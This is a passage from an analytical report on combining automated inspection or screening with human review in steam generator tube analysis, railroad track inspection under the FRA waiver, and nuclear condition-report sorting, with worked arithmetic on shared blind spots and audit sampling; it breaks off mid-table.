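The results also depend heavily on the settings. The researchers raised the voltage needed to report a free-span flaw from 0.5 to 0.6 volts in one set of rules and to 0.7 in the other, as a plant might do to cope with noisy data. They also tried ignoring signals with an apparent depth below 10% of the wall. Each change made the program miss flaws it had previously found, and combining them caused the most misses. The industry sensibly required an independent qualified analyst to review and approve any change to a plant's approved settings.

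Modern software may perform very differently from the program tested here. The data are from 1999, the program's user guide dates from 2008, and the researchers tuned the rules to the replica they then tested. The explanation of why the program and the people missed flaws is less dated, because those reasons determine whether the two are useful as a pair.

### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose a plant has 1,000 flaws in its tubes, and each of two analysts misses 10% of them. (All the numbers here are invented.) If their errors are independent, the secondary analyst will miss 10% of the 100 flaws that the primary analyst misses. Together they miss

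0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

or 10 flaws.

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 flaws produce no signal that either analyst could recognise. Each analyst still misses 100 flaws in total: these 50 and another 50 of the remaining 950. If their errors on the 950 are independent, the number they both miss is

50 + 950 × (50/950)² ≈ 53,

or about 5.3%. The individual miss rates are the same as before, but the pair misses five times as many flaws.

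Better training would hardly help. If each analyst missed half as many visible flaws, the total would fall only from 53 to 51. A better probe that made half of the invisible flaws visible would reduce it to about 28. When two reviewers share a blind spot, giving one of them different evidence is usually better than making both more careful.

Errors can coincide even if no flaw is completely invisible. Let half of the flaws be hard, so that each analyst misses 19% of them, and half easy, so that each misses 1%. Each analyst still misses 10% overall. But even if they judge every flaw independently, together they miss

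(0.19² + 0.01²) / 2 ≈ 1.8%,

nearly twice as many as the simple multiplication suggests. The reason is that a flaw the primary analyst has missed is probably one of the hard ones.

The same effect can work in the plant's favour. Suppose a person misses 19% of one kind of flaw and 1% of another, while a program misses 1% of the first kind and 19% of the second. Each again misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.19 × 0.01, or about 0.2%. This is the best argument for pairing a person with software, and it depends on the two missing different kinds of flaw. The same reasoning applies to two engineers searching a design for hazards, and to a railway that uses machines to make up for fewer human inspections.

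### Why human and software errors differ

Argonne's two studies show such a difference for intergranular attack, which is corrosion along the boundaries between the metal's grains. NRC found that human analysts could easily detect it with a bobbin coil once it was more than 40% through the wall, although the replica had only a few such flaws. The program often missed it. Nearly all the flaws with strong signals that the program failed to report in the free span were of this kind, because their phase was outside the range its rules allowed. A person could investigate a large signal even if it did not look like a typical crack.

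Relaxing the rules would have let these signals through, but the NRC warns that this could cause an unacceptable number of false calls. The program could also apply the wrong rules if it misplaced a support plate, or miss a flaw in a gap between two regions. A person looking at the whole trace might notice either mistake.

Software applies the same rules to every tube and avoids some mistakes that people make. Some teams missed flaws with very clear signals, possibly because the analysts were tired, though nobody recorded what time of day they examined those signals. Analysts could also concentrate on a small part of a very long flaw and overlook the rest.

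### Why they coincide

Both analysts work from the same probe data, so if the probe hardly responds to a flaw, replacing one of them with software will not help much. One worn section at a support plate had lost almost half its wall thickness, but all eleven human teams missed it because the signal was practically indiscernible. The program missed many weak signals too, along with cracks whose signals were lost in the larger signal from a dent.

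People and software can also share a blind spot because of their training. According to the NRC, the database used to qualify software contained types of damage similar to those in the database used to qualify people. If a type of damage is missing from both, neither test will show that the analysts cannot recognise it.

The NRC mainly warns that a rule-based program may miss a new kind of damage if nobody included examples of it when setting the rules. It also notes that supports can move during operation, which could mislead a program that relies on their positions. It recommends keeping some human analysis, especially when software would otherwise replace both analysts. Human analysts may also miss new kinds of damage, since they have fixed ideas of what flaws look like. But they can report something odd without having a rule for it, which gives a plant a better chance of finding the problem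 early.

### What the resolution analyst never sees

A resolution analyst receives the reports of two other analysts. If both miss a flaw, the resolution analyst has no disagreement to resolve and no reported flaw to confirm. In the invented example, the 53 flaws that both analysts missed would never reach even a highly skilled resolution analyst.

The calculation also assumes that the resolution analyst accepts every correct report. NRC describes three hard-to-interpret cracks at support plates. Eleven teams analyzed each crack, giving 33 cases. The primary analyst, the secondary analyst or both correctly reported the crack in at least 26 cases, but the resolution analysts got only 17 right. In 13 cases they dismissed a correct report. NRC chose these cracks because the analysts had disagreed about them, so the results do not represent ordinary performance. Still, the agency suggests it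 might be prudent to limit the resolution analysts' influence over such signals.

Follow-up data can also mislead analysts. One of the three cracks was short but went 99% of the way through the wall. It gave a strong signal of 4.5 to 8 volts on the bobbin coil, but only about 0.2 volts on the rotating probe, which analysts use to check the bobbin coil. At least some teams missed the crack in the rotating probe data, although the tube would have leaked at well below three times the normal pressure difference.

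Software could make wrong dismissals more common if it sends the resolution analyst many more false calls. An analyst who has just rejected 80 false calls may reject the next report too quickly. A plant could test for this by adding signals from known flaws to the resolution analyst's queue and counting how many are wrongly dismissed. To measure how many flaws never reach the queue, it would have to add known flaws to the original data before the primary and secondary analysts examine it.

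### Several algorithms in one pass

Framatome, a French nuclear company, sells an automatic analysis system called AIDA. The company says in a 2023 product sheet that plants have used it more than 150 times at over 57 nuclear units in 19 years. AIDA can do a dual analysis, in which two separate analyses replace the two analysts, or a single-pass analysis, in which one integrated system applies several algorithms to the data, including four for bobbin coil data. Framatome says the single-pass version complies with the eighth revision of EPRI's guidelines.

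The company also says that AIDA takes one or two seconds per tube and typically needs a third of the crew required for manual analysis. At that speed, analyzing a steam generator with 5,000 tubes would take about one and a half to three hours. The company claims a high probability of detection and few false calls, but its sheet gives no figures for either. The sheet also does not specify whether anyone in the smaller crew looks at tubes in which the system has found nothing.

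In a single-pass analysis, the plant depends on differences between algorithms inside one product. This can work if the algorithms miss different flaws, but they analyse the same probe data and one company has configured them. A plant should therefore ask how many known flaws all the algorithms missed in a test, as well as how many each missed. If two algorithms each miss 10 of 100 flaws and their errors are independent, they should share about one miss. If they share six, the second algorithm adds much less protection than its own miss rate suggests.

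AIDA can compare a tube's data with data from earlier inspections and flag changes, which might help with new kinds of damage. A new form of corrosion could show up as a change even if no rule describes it, as long as it alters the signal enough and the earlier data are good. This comparison adds evidence, which running another algorithm on the same scan would not.

### Machine learning for welds

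Researchers have also tried machine learning on ultrasonic weld scans, in which a probe sends sound into the metal and records the echoes. A model learns from examples of welds with and without flaws instead of following hand-written rules. In a cautious trial, the model marks suspicious areas and an inspector reviews each one.

This sounds like having two analysts, but it may provide much less protection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model misses 10% of flaws and the inspector looks only at the marked areas. Even a perfect inspector would leave the 10% undetected. If the inspector also wrongly rejected 5% of the correct marks, the total would rise to

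0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%.

If the inspector instead examined the whole scan separately and also missed 10%, the two together would miss 1%, provided their errors were independent and someone followed up every report from either.

The separate examination takes more time. Inspectors should record their findings before they see the model's, as engineers should with their reasons for a concession. The trial should also include welds with known flaws of kinds absent from the model's training data. Otherwise, a good score would show only that the model can find the kinds of flaw its developers already knew about.

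## Railway track: automated measurement and fewer visual inspections

On American railways, machines measure the position of the rails and inspectors look mostly for other kinds of defect, unlike in steam generator inspection, where software and people are both used to find flaws in the same signals. The two railway methods therefore complement each other, but neither can easily replace the other. Even so, since March 2026 some railroads have halved their visual inspections on track that machines measure regularly, under a five-year waiver from the US regulator.

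### What the machines measure

Automated track inspection usually means a track geometry measurement system, a set of lasers and other sensors on a railcar or locomotive. The system measures the rails as the vehicle moves, and software compares the results with legal limits. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025), or FRA, counts six kinds of geometry defect in its waiver:

- gauge, the distance between the rails
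- profile, how even each rail is along its length
- alignment, how straight or smoothly curved each rail is
- crosslevel, the difference in height between the two rails
- warp, how much the crosslevel changes over a short distance
- Vmax, the speed limit that a curve's shape allows

The FreightWaves opinion column *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* points out that automated systems can measure track under the weight of a loaded train. Rails that look correctly spaced to someone walking past may spread when a train presses on them.

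A geometry system cannot detect a cracked joint, a missing spike, a blocked drain or a rock on the line. It may detect the consequences later, for example if so many spikes are missing that a rail moves. But a cracked joint can break before the geometry changes, and heavy rain can wash out the ground under a track the day after a machine has measured it.

The waiver depends entirely on conventional measurement. Cameras with learned image recognition could in principle check for missing fasteners or decayed ties, the beams that support the rails. FRA lets railroads submit data from vision systems, tie grading and ground-penetrating radar but does not require any of it, and the results do not affect whether a railroad may reduce its inspections. CSX, a large railroad in the eastern United States, plans to use nine autonomous boxcars, two geometry cars and one locomotive-based system, according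 to *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) by BMWED, the track workers' union, which describes all three types as geometry platforms.

### What the railroads asked for and what they got

In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, asked FRA to relax the inspection rules for railroads that measured their track by machine every month. FRA granted part of the request on 5 December 2025:

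| | Existing rule | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection of busy main track | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Traversal of each main track | Every two weeks | Once a month | Every two weeks |
| Action on a geometry defect | Immediately, if an inspector finds it | Within 72 hours, if a machine finds it | Within 24 hours of notification |
| Action on a severe geometry defect | Immediately, if an inspector finds it | Within 48 hours, if a machine finds it | Immediately on notification |

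The request would have cut visual inspections from about 104 a year to 24, but the decision allows a cut only to 52. An inspector on one track can also look across at the next, so the traversal rule ensures that someone regularly rides or walks along each main track.

FRA chose one visit a week because that was the most common schedule in earlier trials. It wanted to see this schedule tried widely before considering further cuts, and will review the results after the first year. The waiver is open to all railroads and expires after five years, although they can apply for an extension.

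### Who checks the measurements

Before using the new procedures, a railroad must train its track inspectors, their immediate supervisors and other affected staff in them. Someone "trained and qualified by the railroad" must then review all the machine data. This reviewer can reject a reading as erroneous, such as a sudden jump in gauge at a frog, the part of a switch where two rails cross. Every other reading outside the limits counts as a defect, and someone must check it on the ground and record a measurement.

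A reviewer can wrongly reject a reading, much as a resolution analyst can dismiss a real flaw in a steam generator tube, and the rejected reading may never get that check. The reviewer also affects the railroad's deadline for acting, because "notification" occurs when the reviewer validates the data. If a machine detects a defect on Monday and the reviewer validates it on Wednesday, the railroad has until Thursday to slow trains or take other protective action. FRA requires reviewers to work promptly and without unreasonable delay, but sets no limit in hours.

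Railroads must also stay within two thresholds for geometry defects found by machine. A defect counts if trains would have to slow by at least one speed class for the track to comply. On track with a freight speed limit of 60 mph, one class down is 40 mph and two classes down is 25 mph. The thresholds are 2.0 defects per 100 miles tested, and 0.1 per 100 miles for defects that require a drop of two or more classes. If a group of lines exceeds either threshold, its inspectors must return to twice-weekly visits from the next inspection week until the rate falls. The railroads had asked for a two-month grace period.

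A railroad can reduce its monthly defect rate by testing the same track more often. Suppose a machine finds three defects in 100 miles, the railroad repairs them, and a second run over the same track that month finds none. The first run's rate of 3.0 per 100 miles suspends the reduced inspection schedule, but the monthly average is 3 defects per 200 miles, or 1.5 per 100. This is a legitimate way to lower the rate because the repairs improve the track. However, FRA forbids railroads from slowing all trains just before a test, which loosens the limits, and then lifting the restriction without doing any maintenance.

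The grouping of lines also affects how often inspectors must visit them. CSX put all 40 of its subdivisions, with 4,516 miles of track, into one group. A single run over all of it could find 90 defects on one short line without exceeding 2.0 per 100 miles. CSX would still have to deal with each defect, but inspectors would not have to visit that line more often. But if the group exceeds a threshold, CSX loses the reduced schedule everywhere.

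Each month, railroads must report their defects, visual inspections, missed inspections and derailments to FRA, including an analysis of any derailment that the track caused. FRA says it will publish the reports with its own analysis. Railroads must also report every derailment on waiver track within 24 hours, however small the damage. FRA can pause the waiver even for a railroad that has met all the conditions.

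### What the pilots showed

The largest railroads proposed and ran the pilots, which FRA began to approve in 2018. Five test programs combined machine runs with slightly different schedules of visual inspection, and BNSF later expanded its program under a separate waiver from February 2021. According to FRA, several of the railroads never reduced their visual inspections below the legal minimum. Their programs could show what machines add to ordinary inspections, but not the effect of cutting those inspections.

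FRA analysed the data in 2023 and concluded that the machines had shown "potential safety benefits" and that a fuller assessment would need more use and evaluation. A working group of its safety advisory committee met 11 times but could not agree on a recommendation.

The number railroads cite most prominently comes from Ted Greener of the Association of American Railroads, who told FreightWaves that automated inspection had reduced geometry defects by 90% "in some cases". His statement does not specify the railroad, the period or the baseline, and FRA's decision letter contains no defect counts from the pilots. Such a reduction is plausible if machines find old defects and crews repair them, but the railroads could get the same benefit and keep both weekly inspections.

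There are better arguments for the waiver. Inspectors' time is limited, and the railroads say they could reassign inspectors to higher-risk places, which might include switches and joints. Fewer routine trips might also mean fewer injuries to inspectors. Weekly inspection also has a partial precedent. Long Island Rail Road still operates under a waiver from the 1970s that allows one visual inspection a week, with quarterly measurements by a staffed geometry car, but FRA treats commuter railroads separately because their equipment and operations differ from those of freight railroads.

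CSX's own figures also support automated measurement. In April 2026, before its planned start under the waiver, its inspectors covered 56,989 miles and found no geometry defects, while machines found 60 in 26,730 miles, according to BMWED. Inspectors who checked the machines' defects could not find 33% of them. Some of these were probably false alarms, but others may have been real defects that appeared only under the weight of a train. Excluding that 33%, the machines still found about 40 defects that the routine visual inspections had missed.

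However, FRA's conditions do not require railroads to send the freed inspectors to switches and joints. Railroads can volunteer data to show earlier repairs, fewer injuries or better efficiency, but CSX declined. CSX's results will therefore not test those three claims, which the industry used to justify the request.

### Hazards that inspectors find

On 25 September 2021, an Amtrak passenger train derailed on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana, killing three passengers and injuring 49 other people. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats (2025) attribute the accident to bad track conditions. They quote the final report by the NTSB, which warned that automated inspections miss many hazards that people can detect, and "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track".

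The NTSB's warning applies to the waiver even though an inspector still comes once a week, because a machine run is used to justify cancelling the other visit. But the warning does not establish how much risk the cancellation adds, which depends on how often dangerous defects appear between weekly visits and how quickly they get worse.

The Democrats counted 17 types of defect that inspectors can identify and geometry systems cannot, including broken rails, drainage problems and washouts. Twelve members of the U.S. Senate (2025) made a similar argument against the request, also citing broken ties, missing spikes and obstructions. They pointed out that the railroads had not explained how looking for these problems up to 75% less often would reduce derailments.

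BMWED claims that machines can detect only 26% of track defects and that only people can find the other 74%. These percentages may refer to types of defect rather than individual defects, since the waiver's six geometry measurements and the Democrats' 17 other types make 23, and 17/23 is 74%. In data BNSF submitted to FRA, 98% of the defects inspectors reported (6,986 of 7,142) had nothing to do with geometry. That percentage counts a loose spike the same as a broken rail, so it does not measure danger either.

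An unnamed CSX inspector told the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet, that dispatchers always send the machines down the same tracks and that two tracks in his territory never get a run (*US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver*, 2026). If CSX includes those tracks in the waiver as main track or sidings, it must now test them every month. He also said many inspectors still cannot see the machines' data or have only just gained access. Lack of access would be a serious weakness, because an inspector who knows that the gauge is slowly widening at one spot can look there for the cause.

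Cardwell (2025), in *BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision*, stresses that the union supports the machines as a supplement to visual inspection. Jared Cassity of SMART-TD, another rail union, raised the main objection in trade journalist Lassen's (2025) *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*: nothing had prevented railroads from using more machines without a waiver. They needed permission only to inspect less often. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) presents the machines as a complement to visual inspection and describes the changes to other inspections as minor, without mentioning that railroads may halve those inspections.

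The objection is convincing for track geometry, because the railroads can benefit from automated measurement without cutting any visual inspections. The remaining questions are cost and where inspectors' time does the most good. The railroads could have a good case on these, but they would need evidence about the defects that only inspectors find.

### The first months

Union Pacific started on 29 March 2026, and BNSF followed on its southern territory on 5 April. BMWED says both have reduced visual inspections there to once a week. CSX told FRA that it would start on 1 July, on about 3,000 route miles that include most of the corridor along Interstate 95. The union's figures for CSX predate 1 July, so they can't be used to judge how the reduced schedule has worked there.

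The union has published counts from the other two railroads' submissions:

| Railroad and period | Defects inspectors found | Defects machines found |
|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific, before the start | 645 | 35 |
| Union Pacific, first month | About 610 | 90 |
| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | 157 |

BMWED emphasises that BNSF's inspectors found more than 16 defects for each one the machines found. A high ratio is expected, because inspectors look for many more kinds of defect. It confirms that railroads still need inspectors, which is consistent with the waiver, but it cannot be used to work out how many defects a second weekly visit would have caught sooner.

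More surprisingly, BNSF's submission before the start showed that its inspectors had found at least 42 geometry defects severe enough to require a drop of two or more speed classes, while its machines had found only 10. This is possibly because inspectors passed more often and so were more likely to reach a fast-developing defect first. In both railroads' data, the union also found defects that inspectors discovered after a machine had passed. The machine may have missed them, or they may have developed afterwards.

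BMWED complains that the railroads submitted summaries instead of the underlying measurements, and that neither railroad achieved full machine coverage at first. FRA had to monitor them to make sure they did not reduce visual inspections where machine runs were missing. The letter requires "all TGMS inspection records" (TGMS is the geometry system), but whether that includes the raw measurements is debatable. Without those measurements, outsiders cannot tell whether a machine recorded a defect that the reviewer then rejected.

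Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August, and trains derailed just west of the city on 11 August and 23 October. But the railroad told the Altoona Mirror (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026) that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region. If so, fewer inspections cannot have caused the derailments. For the same reason, a good record there could not have shown that fewer inspections are safe, and FRA excludes data from track where inspections were not reduced when it assesses that question.

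### Why the defect counts cannot settle the question

Even a 90% fall in geometry defects would reveal little about cracked joints or missing spikes, because the machines do not measure them and neither threshold includes them. Railroads must report the defects inspectors find, but the number of those defects is a poor guide to the effect of fewer visual inspections.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten joints crack each week on a line and that inspectors always notice a cracked joint when they pass. They find ten cracks a week whether they visit once or twice, but the cracks stay in the track longer with one visit. On average, a crack goes unnoticed for half the interval between visits, which is 1.75 days with two evenly spaced visits a week and 3.5 days with one. If 20 trains run each day, about 70 trains instead of 35 pass over each crack before inspectors find it.

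The delay is longer if inspectors miss some cracks. If the probability of detection is *p* on each visit and the visits are *T* days apart, the average wait is

*T* × (1/*p* − 1/2).

If each visit has a 50% chance of finding a crack, the average wait is 5.25 days with two visits a week and 10.5 days with one. In this simple model, halving the number of visits always doubles the wait, but the number of cracks found each week eventually returns to ten. Union Pacific's counts of 645 before the start and about 610 after it are therefore consistent with defects staying in the track twice as long. They do not prove that this happened, since the months may differ in weather and other ways.

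Derailments matter most, but they are too rare to show quickly whether safety has changed. If a group of lines averages four derailments a year from defects that only inspectors can find, there is a 37% chance of five or more in any year even if nothing has changed. A before-and-after comparison could also credit the waiver with improvements that had already begun. The twelve senators wrote that the freight derailment rate fell by 18% in 2024, the year before the waiver.

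A better test would keep the second weekly visit on a random tenth of the waiver track and count the defects found. If inspectors kept finding about 2,560 defects a month in BNSF's southern territory, a tenth of it would yield about 256, and they would find roughly half of those, about 128, on the extra visit. Inspectors would record the type and severity of each, and engineers could estimate how many might have caused an accident before the next weekly visit. If nearly all were minor, the railroads would have a good argument that the second visit was wasteful.

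The sample has to be random because railroads already make extra inspections where they expect trouble, such as in very hot weather. Comparing those places with the rest would make frequent inspection seem associated with bad track. FRA already asks railroads to record the reason for each visual inspection when practicable, so much of the reporting system exists. FRA's own measurement vehicles would be less useful for this because they also measure geometry.

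### The proposal in Congress

In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 35 to 31 to add a twice-weekly inspection requirement to a large transport bill, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) would require a qualified inspector to look at main track rated Class 3 or higher (40 mph or more for freight) twice a week, with at least a day between inspections. Railroads would have to act immediately on any defect, whether a person or a machine found it.

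The amendment would also require machine measurements, but on most freight lines only one to four times a year, rather than monthly as under the waiver. It would prohibit waivers for any method that does not detect all the unsafe conditions in the regulations. A geometry system could not meet that requirement however well it worked, and a camera system probably could not either. The prohibition would prevent visual inspections from being replaced by machines that cannot do the same job, but it might also prevent a trial like the one with a random tenth of the track, if the rest of the track were inspected less often.

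The full House never voted on the bill. Land Line, in *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*, expected Congress to extend the existing transport law instead and leave a long-term bill to the new Congress that convenes on 3 January 2027. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, argues for abandoning the old bill. But Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the House committee, has said he will not start from scratch. Larsen had signed the Democrats' letter against the railroads' request, but he voted against the amendment because of an agreement with the committee's Republican chairman. Unless Congress acts or FRA changes its decision, railroads can continue with weekly inspections until December 2030.

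## Nuclear plant problem reports: automatic sorting and root causes

Staff at an American nuclear plant report almost anything that looks wrong, whereas railroad inspectors look for defects that the regulations list. The examples in *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, a page from the nuclear industry's trade body, NEI, range from a cracked sidewalk to conditions that may make the plant unsafe. A typical plant receives 10,000 or more of these reports a year. Senior staff from several disciplines read them to find the few that matter for safety, and software now does part of this work.

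### From a report to a correction

A worker who notices a problem at the plant records it in a condition report. In the process that EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022) describes, the worker's manager checks the report first. A screening committee then decides how significant the problem is, which group will deal with it and what that group must do. Senior managers review these decisions. The responsible group investigates as deeply as the problem's significance requires, corrects the problem and closes the report.

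One utility in EPRI's survey had a plant with about 9,000 problem reports a year. The plant's screening group of five or six people met four times a week, with input from 20 to 30 others, and a management team met three times a week to review the results. Screening cost about $1.01 million a year, or $112 per report.

The committee's decision on significance also determines what the law requires. Criterion XVI of the federal quality rules, which NRC (2009) reproduces, requires plants to promptly identify and correct every condition adverse to quality. If the condition is significant, the plant must also determine its cause, act to prevent a recurrence, document all of this and report it to the appropriate levels of management.

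Suppose the seal on a cooling pump leaks and the committee grades the problem as minor. A mechanic replaces the seal and closes the report. If the seal failed because the pump's shaft is misaligned, the new one will probably fail too. If the committee had graded the leak as significant, the plant would have had to look for the cause.

Grading is hard because the same words can describe a trivial problem or a serious one. A slow oil leak might not matter on a pump with two spares but could be serious on one that has to run in an emergency. According to Uesaka's *Improvement of the Corrective Action Program in the decommissioning plant*, the industry's guidance, NEI 16-07, takes into account how much a condition affects the areas of safety that the regulator monitors.

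The process also depends on people writing reports, because better sorting cannot help with problems that nobody reports. After an incident in February 2021, the research reactor at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had to rebuild its corrective action program, which had proved ineffective. Gahan (2023), in *NCNR Corrective Action Program Implementation*, says experience with the old program had led staff to see it as a paperwork exercise at best.

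### How the sorting tools work

Developers train most of the tools on tens of thousands of old reports, each labeled with the grade and responsible group the committee chose. The model learns which words, equipment and departments tend to go with each decision. For a new report, it produces a grade and a confidence score. If the score is above a set threshold, the report can skip the committee.

EPRI advises against sorting the reports with hand-written rules. A rule that treats the words "high-pressure safety injection" as evidence of a safety problem would also flag a report that an operator was late for training on that system.

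The best-known commercial product is CAP AI, from the American company Nuclearn. SJF Ventures' *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* says roughly half of the US nuclear fleet uses it to sort reports into categories and route them to the right people. Nuclearn's co-founder, Jerrold Vincent, told the trade publication Latitude Media that plants used to need a team for this job and that his company's platform can do it automatically (*How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development*).

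Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, has developed research tools for the same purpose. Its *Models For Automated Screening Of Condition Report* software helps staff judge a report's importance and priority. Another INL tool, MIRACLE, is meant to relieve experienced staff who spend tens of hours on reports about anything from broken office chairs to broken pipes, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. MIRACLE finds topics by looking for words that tend to occur together, according to EPRI. It might group reports that contain "seal", "leak" and "pump" even if nobody had labelled them as related.

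The results in EPRI's survey, which gives the utilities letters instead of names, vary widely:

| Utility | What the software did | Result by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Recommended grades to the screening group | 96.9% accuracy on whether a problem was adverse to quality, 83.1% on severity |
| E | Predicted priority in a pilot | About 79% accuracy, too low to automate |
| G | Screened about 20% of reports by itself | 100% accuracy on severity, according to the survey |

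EPRI hired Nuclearn, which sells such tools, to write this guidance for the industry. The guidance is still frank about failures. A common mistake is to judge a tool by its overall accuracy. EPRI calls 90% accuracy "basically meaningless" if 88% of the reports have the same outcome.

The savings may also be overstated. EPRI puts the new cost of screening at about $13 per report, but Utility D's software alone costs almost $14 per report ($125,000 a year divided by 9,000 reports). EPRI's figure therefore leaves nothing to pay the people who review the software's recommendations.

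### What "automated" meant for 38,000 reports

The best reported results for these tools come from SJF Ventures, an investor in Nuclearn. It says that in "one case", CAP AI and Nuclearn's Maintenance Rule tool "automated 87% of over 38,000 condition reports", saved engineers more than 5,600 hours and were 99.95% accurate.

The Maintenance Rule is a federal regulation on whether maintenance keeps important equipment working. Under it, an engineer must judge whether a reported problem stopped a piece of equipment from doing its job. Jensen Hughes, an engineering consultancy developing a similar tool, says on its page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Manual Incident Report Review by 60%* that this review is extremely resource-intensive because an engineer must do it for every report.

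"Automated" could mean that the software routed the reports, graded them or closed them. SJF describes CAP AI as sorting and routing reports, and a Maintenance Rule review is a form of grading. It does not claim that the software closed any. The time saved also suggests routing and grading:

0.87 × 38,000 ≈ 33,000 reports, and 5,600 hours / 33,000 ≈ 10 minutes each.

An engineer can read and classify a report in ten minutes but can rarely investigate and correct the problem in that time. However, if reports that the software grades as minor need no further work, grading a report as minor has much the same effect as closing it.

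Other plants should not expect to automate 87% of their reports. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk*, a marketing page, bases its estimate of savings on about 40 reports a day, 15 minutes each and about 50% automated, which comes to about 1,800 hours a year. At Utility G, the model could have handled about 40% of Maintenance Rule reviews. The 87% may be mostly Maintenance Rule reviews of reports clearly unrelated to equipment failures, but SJF does not break the figure down.

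Even with 99.95% accuracy, the tool could miss about 10% of the significant reports. That accuracy allows for about 17 errors in 33,000 reports. If 0.5% of the reports are significant, there are 165 of them, and all 17 errors could be among those. In that case, a program that graded every report as minor would be 99.5% accurate.

### How many serious reports could go missing

The 0.5% is an assumption, but a realistic one. At Utility A, reports in the three most severe grades made up less than 1% of about 410,000. If the tool misses 2% of the 165 significant reports, it misses

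165 × 0.02 ≈ 3.

Nobody would be required to look for the causes of those three problems. The group that receives a report might still notice that it should have a higher grade, and at Utility G, automatically screened reports also go to a management review. But managers who have come to trust the software may not closely read reports of problems it has graded as minor.

Committees also make mistakes. EPRI estimates, from experience rather than a formal study, that people get the most important fields wrong 1% to 2% of the time. A committee that missed 2% of significant reports would also lose about three. It is therefore unreasonable for some plant staff to demand that a tool never make a mistake. It is fairer to compare the tool with the committee, as long as the plant compares how many significant reports each misses rather than their total errors.

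The choice of threshold affects how many serious reports go missing. EPRI gives an example in which automating a report correctly saves $100 and automating it wrongly costs $2,400. The plant should then automate a report only if the tool is at least

2,400 / (2,400 + 100) = 96%

likely to be right. At that level, 100 reports save 96 × $100 = $9,600, and the four errors cost the same amount.

This calculation uses an average cost for all errors, but hiding a serious problem could cost far more than sending a report to the wrong department. If hiding a serious problem cost $1 million, the same formula would give a threshold of 99.99%. EPRI warns that models' confidence scores are almost always somewhat inaccurate, so a plant could not rely on a score to distinguish 99.99% from 99.9%. It advises plants to start with very high thresholds. Plants can also send certain reports to people whatever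 the score, such as those about safety culture and those unlike anything in the training data.

The consultancy ScottMadden asks whether every condition report still needs to go to the screening committee. A report of a cracked sidewalk surely doesn't. Engineers could spend the time they save on difficult reports, and EPRI says some plants may choose to do this instead of cutting the total effort. But the fewer reports people read, the more the plant depends on checks of the rest.

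### What an audit can find

Suppose auditors pick 1,000 of the 33,000 automated reports at random and find no errors. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The auditors can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.3%, which allows for as many as 99 wrongly graded reports. Most of these might be harmless, but they could easily include the three that matter. A random sample of 1,000 has only about a 9% chance of containing any of those three.

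A random sample also contains only about five significant reports, too few to measure well how often the tool misses them. To show with 95% confidence that the tool misses less than 2% of significant reports, auditors would need to check its grades on about 150 of the 165 in the whole set and find no misses. A plant could instead test the tool on old significant reports that the developers kept out of its training data.

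EPRI recommends that plants eventually use the normal manual process for 5% to 10% of the reports the tool would have automated. The reviewers should not know which reports are part of the check. Even a 10% sample has only about a 27% chance of including at least one of the three missed reports.

Auditors can improve their chances by oversampling the reports where a mistake would have severe consequences. They cannot use the tool's own grades to choose them, because the tool has graded the missed reports as minor. They need other information, such as whether the equipment is important to safety or has failed before. Suppose 3,000 of the 33,000 reports concern such equipment, and all three missed reports are among them. If the auditors take 800 of their 1,000 reports from this group, they have about a 61% chance of including at least one of the three:

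1 − (2,200 / 3,000)³ ≈ 0.61.

As a result, they learn less about the remaining 30,000 reports. If they check 200 of those and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 450 reports. The tradeoff is worthwhile if the likely errors in this group are as minor as a repair request sent to the wrong workshop. They should still check some of these reports, because their list of important equipment may be incomplete. They should also calculate the error rate for each group separately, since a combined rate would mostly reflect the 800.

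The NRC already tells its inspectors to use risk information when choosing which corrective actions to examine, so the principle is familiar at nuclear plants.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they misgrade 1% of reports, an audit of 1,000 will produce about ten disagreements even if the tool makes no mistakes. Another person has to settle these, preferably without knowing which grade came from the software.

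In 2022, EPRI found that none of the utilities it surveyed monitored its system as core software, although it also described Utility A's Maintenance Rule tool as monitored. Most projects relied on people who were still reviewing nearly all of the output. This review does not cover reports that skip the committee, so a plant needs a separate audit before it lets reports do so.

### Why a pattern is not a cause

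Some tools also help engineers find out why equipment failed. This is difficult because engineers receive huge amounts of data, some as text in condition and maintenance reports and some as numbers from monitoring equipment (INL, 2024). A tool that combines the two could show that several seal failures followed a rise in vibration, and suggest checking the pump's alignment.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the commercial AI application NIVA finds reports of similar past events even when they are worded differently, and its developers plan to pilot a troubleshooting assistant later in 2026. Nuclearn released Equipment AI in July 2026 to help engineers diagnose alarms using sensor data, maintenance records and plant documents, according to a press release that Marlin reposted on an industry forum (*Nuclearn Launches Equipment AI for Real-Time Alarm Diagnosis and Insight*, 2026).

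These tools can suggest where to look, but a pattern can have several explanations. Take an invented plant where the day and night shifts each install 100 pump seals. Seals fail 20% of the time on hard jobs and 5% of the time on easy ones, whoever installs them. The night shift does 80 hard jobs and 20 easy ones, and the day shift does the reverse:

| Shift | Failures on hard jobs | Failures on easy jobs | Total |
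|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 16 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 17 |
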